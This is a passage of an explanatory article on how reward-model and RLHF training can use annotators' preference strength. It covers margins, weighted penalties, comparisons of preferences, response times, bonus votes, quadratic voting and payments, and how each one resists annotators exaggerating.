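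*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to use preference strength in training. In Llama 2, the chosen response had to outscore the other by a margin. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the penalty for each comparison by 3, 2 or 1, so a strong label counted as much as three weak ones.

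These methods can produce opposite rankings from the same labels. Suppose the seven annotators who prefer A call it "slightly better", the three who prefer B call it "significantly better", and a reward model learns from these ten labels alone. With multiplied penalties, A's total weight is 7 and B's is 9, so B scores higher. With margins, A scores about 1.3 points higher than B, compared with 0.85 points higher without strength labels.

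Margins don't help the minority here because they don't scale anyone's weight the way multiplying does. One label's pull on the scores (the slope of its penalty) can never exceed 1, however large its margin. When A and B have equal scores, the three pull toward B with a combined force of almost 3, but the seven pull toward A with 5.1. A developer who wants strong minority preferences to count should therefore check that the training method gives them more weight.

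Multiplied penalties do, but they also reward exaggeration. If one of the seven claims that A is "significantly better", the weights tie at nine each, and if two do, A wins 11 to 9. The top grade at least limits how strong a preference one person can claim, whereas an open-ended amount of money has no such limit.

Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning from the data which score gaps each grade covers. Their method divides the possible gaps into ranges, one for each grade, and adjusts the boundaries during training along with the scores. It made 282 errors on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, a 35% reduction. It also predicted the human grade to within one level for 72.5% of new pairs, on a seven-level scale.

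The comparison with simpler ways of using grades is less clear. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets, and their best method had the highest average RewardBench score in three of the six combinations. Multiplied penalties or a method that treats grades as probabilities scored higher in the other three.

They also tested the effect of wrong labels by shifting every label by one level. This barely affected the RewardBench scores, because the learned boundaries can adapt to a shift. The result is useful if annotators interpret "slightly better" differently from the developer. It is weaker evidence about strategic annotators, who would change labels only on the pairs they want to influence, and often by more than one level.

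Results for training language models directly are also mixed. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adds margins to DPO that rise by the same amount with each grade. A reward model compared the answers with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. The version with margins won 54.8% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model but only 50.6% with a 1-billion-parameter model, which could easily be chance. A version that also corrected for response length and for uncertainty about each prompt won 65.3% of the time with the larger model.

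The gains may be modest partly because people's ratings of strength are unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs labeled "much better" because annotators were so inconsistent about the "slightly better" ones. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some annotators have no real opinion and make up an answer on the spot. Asking these annotators how strong their preference is adds a second made-up answer.

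### Asking which preference is stronger

People may find it easier to compare two preferences than to put a number on either. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing annotators two pairs of responses, with the better response in each already known, and asking which preference is stronger. The pairs can come from different prompts, so an annotator could say that avoiding the medical error matters more than polishing the style. This is the information that was missing in Whitfill and Slocum's proof.

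During training, the model's current score gap for the weaker preference becomes the minimum gap for the stronger one. Each such comparison trains the model only on the stronger preference, so a pair that annotators always call weaker has no direct effect.

A ranking of preferences by strength doesn't settle every trade-off. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and another is better on two others. If the gaps are 3, 2 and 2, the second model is better overall by 4 to 3. If they are 5, 2 and 2, the first is better by 5 to 4, though the gaps rank in the same order. Comparing these gaps with those between other pairs of responses can narrow down their relative sizes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough such comparisons determine a person's utilities up to their zero point and unit.

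Chittepu and colleagues tested the method without human annotators. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of preferences from a set of 5,000. The resulting model won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, as judged by a reward model. A model that used margins from the dataset's numerical scores won 56.9%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by those scores 75% of the time, so the method seems to tolerate a fair amount of noise. But it hardly improved the model's accuracy at picking the better response in new pairs, and it's unknown whether people would give equally useful answers.

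The main drawback is the extra labels. Chittepu and colleagues used about two strength comparisons for every original preference, and training took 1.24 times as long for the same number of steps.

This format limits exaggeration in much the same way as dividing amounts by their standard deviation. An annotator can always report a stronger preference on a favorite pair, but each time has to report a weaker one on another pair, so they can't exaggerate every preference at once. For the same reason, the answers can't show that the three annotators who prefer B care more about that pair than the seven who prefer A do.

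### Response times and agreement

A developer can also try to infer strength from response times, without asking annotators anything extra. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. It uses only the order within each annotator's comparisons, so differences in reading speed between annotators don't matter.

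In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a plain Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance. On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators, response times were not useful. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the annotators also had to rate several qualities of each response and justify their choice, which took up much of the recorded time.

They did save about 30% of the data on MultiPref with a different signal, the level of agreement between the four people who judged each pair. But agreement is not the same as strength, since the ten annotators' seven-to-three split would count as a weak preference for A however strongly the three feel. When the researchers instead used the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear", the RewardBench score rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

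Once annotators know how response times are used, they can effortlessly make selected preferences look strong by clicking quickly on those pairs. A careless annotator may do this by accident. Clicking quickly on every pair wouldn't help, because ranking the pairs by speed would then carry no information. Response times are therefore best used as a supplement on short, simple tasks where annotators don't know that their speed counts.

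### One bonus vote for five comparisons

A vote budget gives everyone the same amount of influence and lets them decide where to use it. Under storable votes, one such scheme, each person gets a stock of votes to spread over several decisions. *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) studies a simpler version in which people vote on several proposals at once and get one bonus vote to add to any one of them.

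Suppose the ten annotators judge five pairs, each with its own responses A and B, and the bonus vote is worth two regular votes. Everyone adds it to the pair they care about most:

| Pair | Each of the seven prefers | Each of the three prefers | Plain votes, A to B | With the bonus, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A by 1 | B by 7 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 2 | A by 6 | B by 2 | 7 to 3 | 21 to 3 |
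| 3 | A by 3 | B by 3 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| 4 | A by 3 | B by 1 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| 5 | A by 3 | B by 1 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |

The bonus votes change the result of Pair 1, the original example, from A to B, which raises total utility by 14 points. They don't change the results of the other four pairs, and A is the better response in all four.

If the bonus were worth only one regular vote, A would still win pair 1 by 7 to 6. But a bonus worth too much can do harm, because it weakens everyone's influence on the pairs where they don't use it. Casella and Gelman find that, for five issues and with people's intensities spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the bonus improves on majority voting only if it's worth less than three regular votes.

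Under these assumptions, and with equal intensity on both sides of each issue, the gains from bonus votes are small. Casella and Gelman measure how much better a voting rule does than deciding at random. With five issues, a single bonus vote increases this advantage by 5% compared with majority voting. Four bonus votes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, with at most one used per issue, increase it by 11%. The gains can be much larger if one side tends to care more. In a large, evenly split electorate, majority voting is then little better than a coin toss, but bonus votes will usually favor the side with more at stake.

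Letting people put several bonus votes on one issue is no improvement over giving them one large bonus vote. In one of Casella and Gelman's examples, everyone puts all their bonus votes on the issue they care about most, so the result is the same.

### Paying for votes with credits

Quadratic voting encourages people to spread their votes across issues. Each person gets a number of credits, and casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Since each additional vote on the same issue costs more than the last, people have a reason to buy some votes on other issues too.

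Lalley and Weyl explain in *Quadratic voting* why the cost should be quadratic. The price of another vote then rises in proportion to the number someone has already bought, so people who spend their credits well buy votes on each issue in proportion to how much they care about it. If every vote cost one credit, they would do best to spend everything on a single issue.

With 100 credits each and fractional votes allowed, the ten annotators would buy 1.25 votes for every point of their utility gap. On pair 1, the seven who prefer A would each cast 1.25 votes, for a total of 8.75, and the three who prefer B would each cast 8.75, for a total of 26.25. The vote totals have the same ratio as the total gaps, 7 to 21, so B wins by the right margin.

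This works only if everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on every pair. In the example, A is sure to win pairs 2 through 5. If two of the seven know this, they can move their bonus votes to pair 1 without losing any other pair, and A then wins pair 1 11 votes to 9. With quadratic voting, three of the seven could also make A win pair 1 by spending all their credits on it. Budgets make exaggeration harder for people who can't predict how others will vote, but they don't always make honesty the best strategy.

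### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show that budgets can in theory prevent overall exaggeration. If a developer knows that people typically have strong preferences about 20% of pairs, the developer could require everyone to report a strong preference on exactly that share. Nobody can then exaggerate overall, and people do best by using their strong reports where they are true.

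As the number of linked decisions grows, the utility lost because people might lie becomes negligible. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a detail of the argument and confirmed that the share of lies shrinks toward zero.

The theorem requires the developer to know how often preferences of each strength occur. As Casella and Gelman point out, it also requires that people's preferences be independent of one another and have the same distribution for every decision. Annotation projects would struggle to meet these conditions, since some topics provoke strong feelings in nearly everyone. Reward models add another problem, because a report on a pair that seems unimportant can also change the scores of responses the annotator cares about.

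### What a budget can't show

A budget can show which pairs matter most to each person, but not whether one person cares more than another overall. Suppose the three annotators who prefer B had gaps only a tenth as large on every pair, so that they preferred B by 0.7 on pair 1. They would still put their bonus vote there, and their credits would buy the same votes. B would win again, but the group would lose 7 points and gain only 2.1.

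Choosing equal budgets therefore means deciding that it is fair for everyone to have the same total influence, however much they care. Some developers will see this as an advantage. Jackson and Sonnenschein's method needs no comparisons of utility between people, so people who reject such comparisons could still accept it. Casella and Gelman make a similar point by asking which rule people would choose before they knew what their preferences would be.

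How well the budget works also depends on which pairs the developer groups together. Someone whose five pairs are all trivial still has a bonus vote to use, while someone who cares deeply about all five can mark only one. Assigning pairs at random makes this fairer on average, and larger groups make it less likely that anyone gets only trivial pairs. But annotators have to compare all the pairs in a group before choosing one, which becomes tiring when the responses are long.

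### Charging for influence

Unlike a budget, money lets someone who cares more about the whole project spend more on it. In a standard scheme associated with the economist William Vickrey, each person pays for the harm their report does to everyone else. If one of the seven who prefer A exaggerated enough to make it win pair 1, the other nine would lose 15 points in total (the three lose 21 and the other six gain 6). The exaggerator would pay the equivalent of 15 points for a gain of 1, so it wouldn't be worth it. If everyone is honest, B wins and nobody pays, because no single annotator's report changes the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proposal to use payments of this kind when combining several reward models. But Lalley and Weyl report that Vickrey himself warned that the exact scheme was usually impractical. Charging people for giving feedback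 would also be strange, and a wealthy annotator could buy influence that a poorer one who cares just as much could not afford. The survey also covers payments that encourage honest answers when nobody can check them, such as rewards for agreeing with other annotators. Rewards for agreement may discourage careless work, but they would penalize an honest minority.

### Formats compared

A developer can ask for both a choice and a strength, by having annotators pick a response first and then say how strong their preference is. If the strengths later look exaggerated, the developer can discard them and still use the choices, because exaggerating doesn't change which response someone picked. The main downside of trying a strength question is then the extra time it takes annotators.

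| Format | What it records | How people can exaggerate | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced binary choice | Which response is better | They can't, if there are two responses and one vote each | Lowest | Annotators have a stake in the result, or the goal is to follow the majority |
| Repeated choices | How consistently someone picks a response | Always pick the same one | Five or more choices per pair | Annotators are honest, and their choices vary |
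| Averaged ratings | A score for each response | Use the ends of the scale | Low | Annotators have no stake, and fixed examples anchor the scale |
| Graded comparison | Which response is better, and roughly by how much | Always give the top grade | Low | Annotators have no stake, and a test shows that the grades improve the model |
| Stated amount of money | The size of the gap | Name high amounts for selected pairs | About 6–10% more time | A few trusted annotators stand in for one developer |
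| Comparison of two preferences | Which of one person's gaps is larger | Call a favorite pair the stronger one | About two extra questions per pair | The developer needs priorities across prompts |
| Response time | Possibly the order of one person's gaps | Click quickly on selected pairs | Almost none | As a supplement, on short and simple tasks |
| Bonus vote or credits | Which pairs matter most to each person | Move votes from safe pairs to close ones | Annotators must consider several pairs together | People have different priorities and can't predict the results |
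| Payments | The size of the gap in money | Exaggerating costs more than it gains, if the scheme charges for the harm to others | Charging people for feedback | A few important decisions, among people with similar means |
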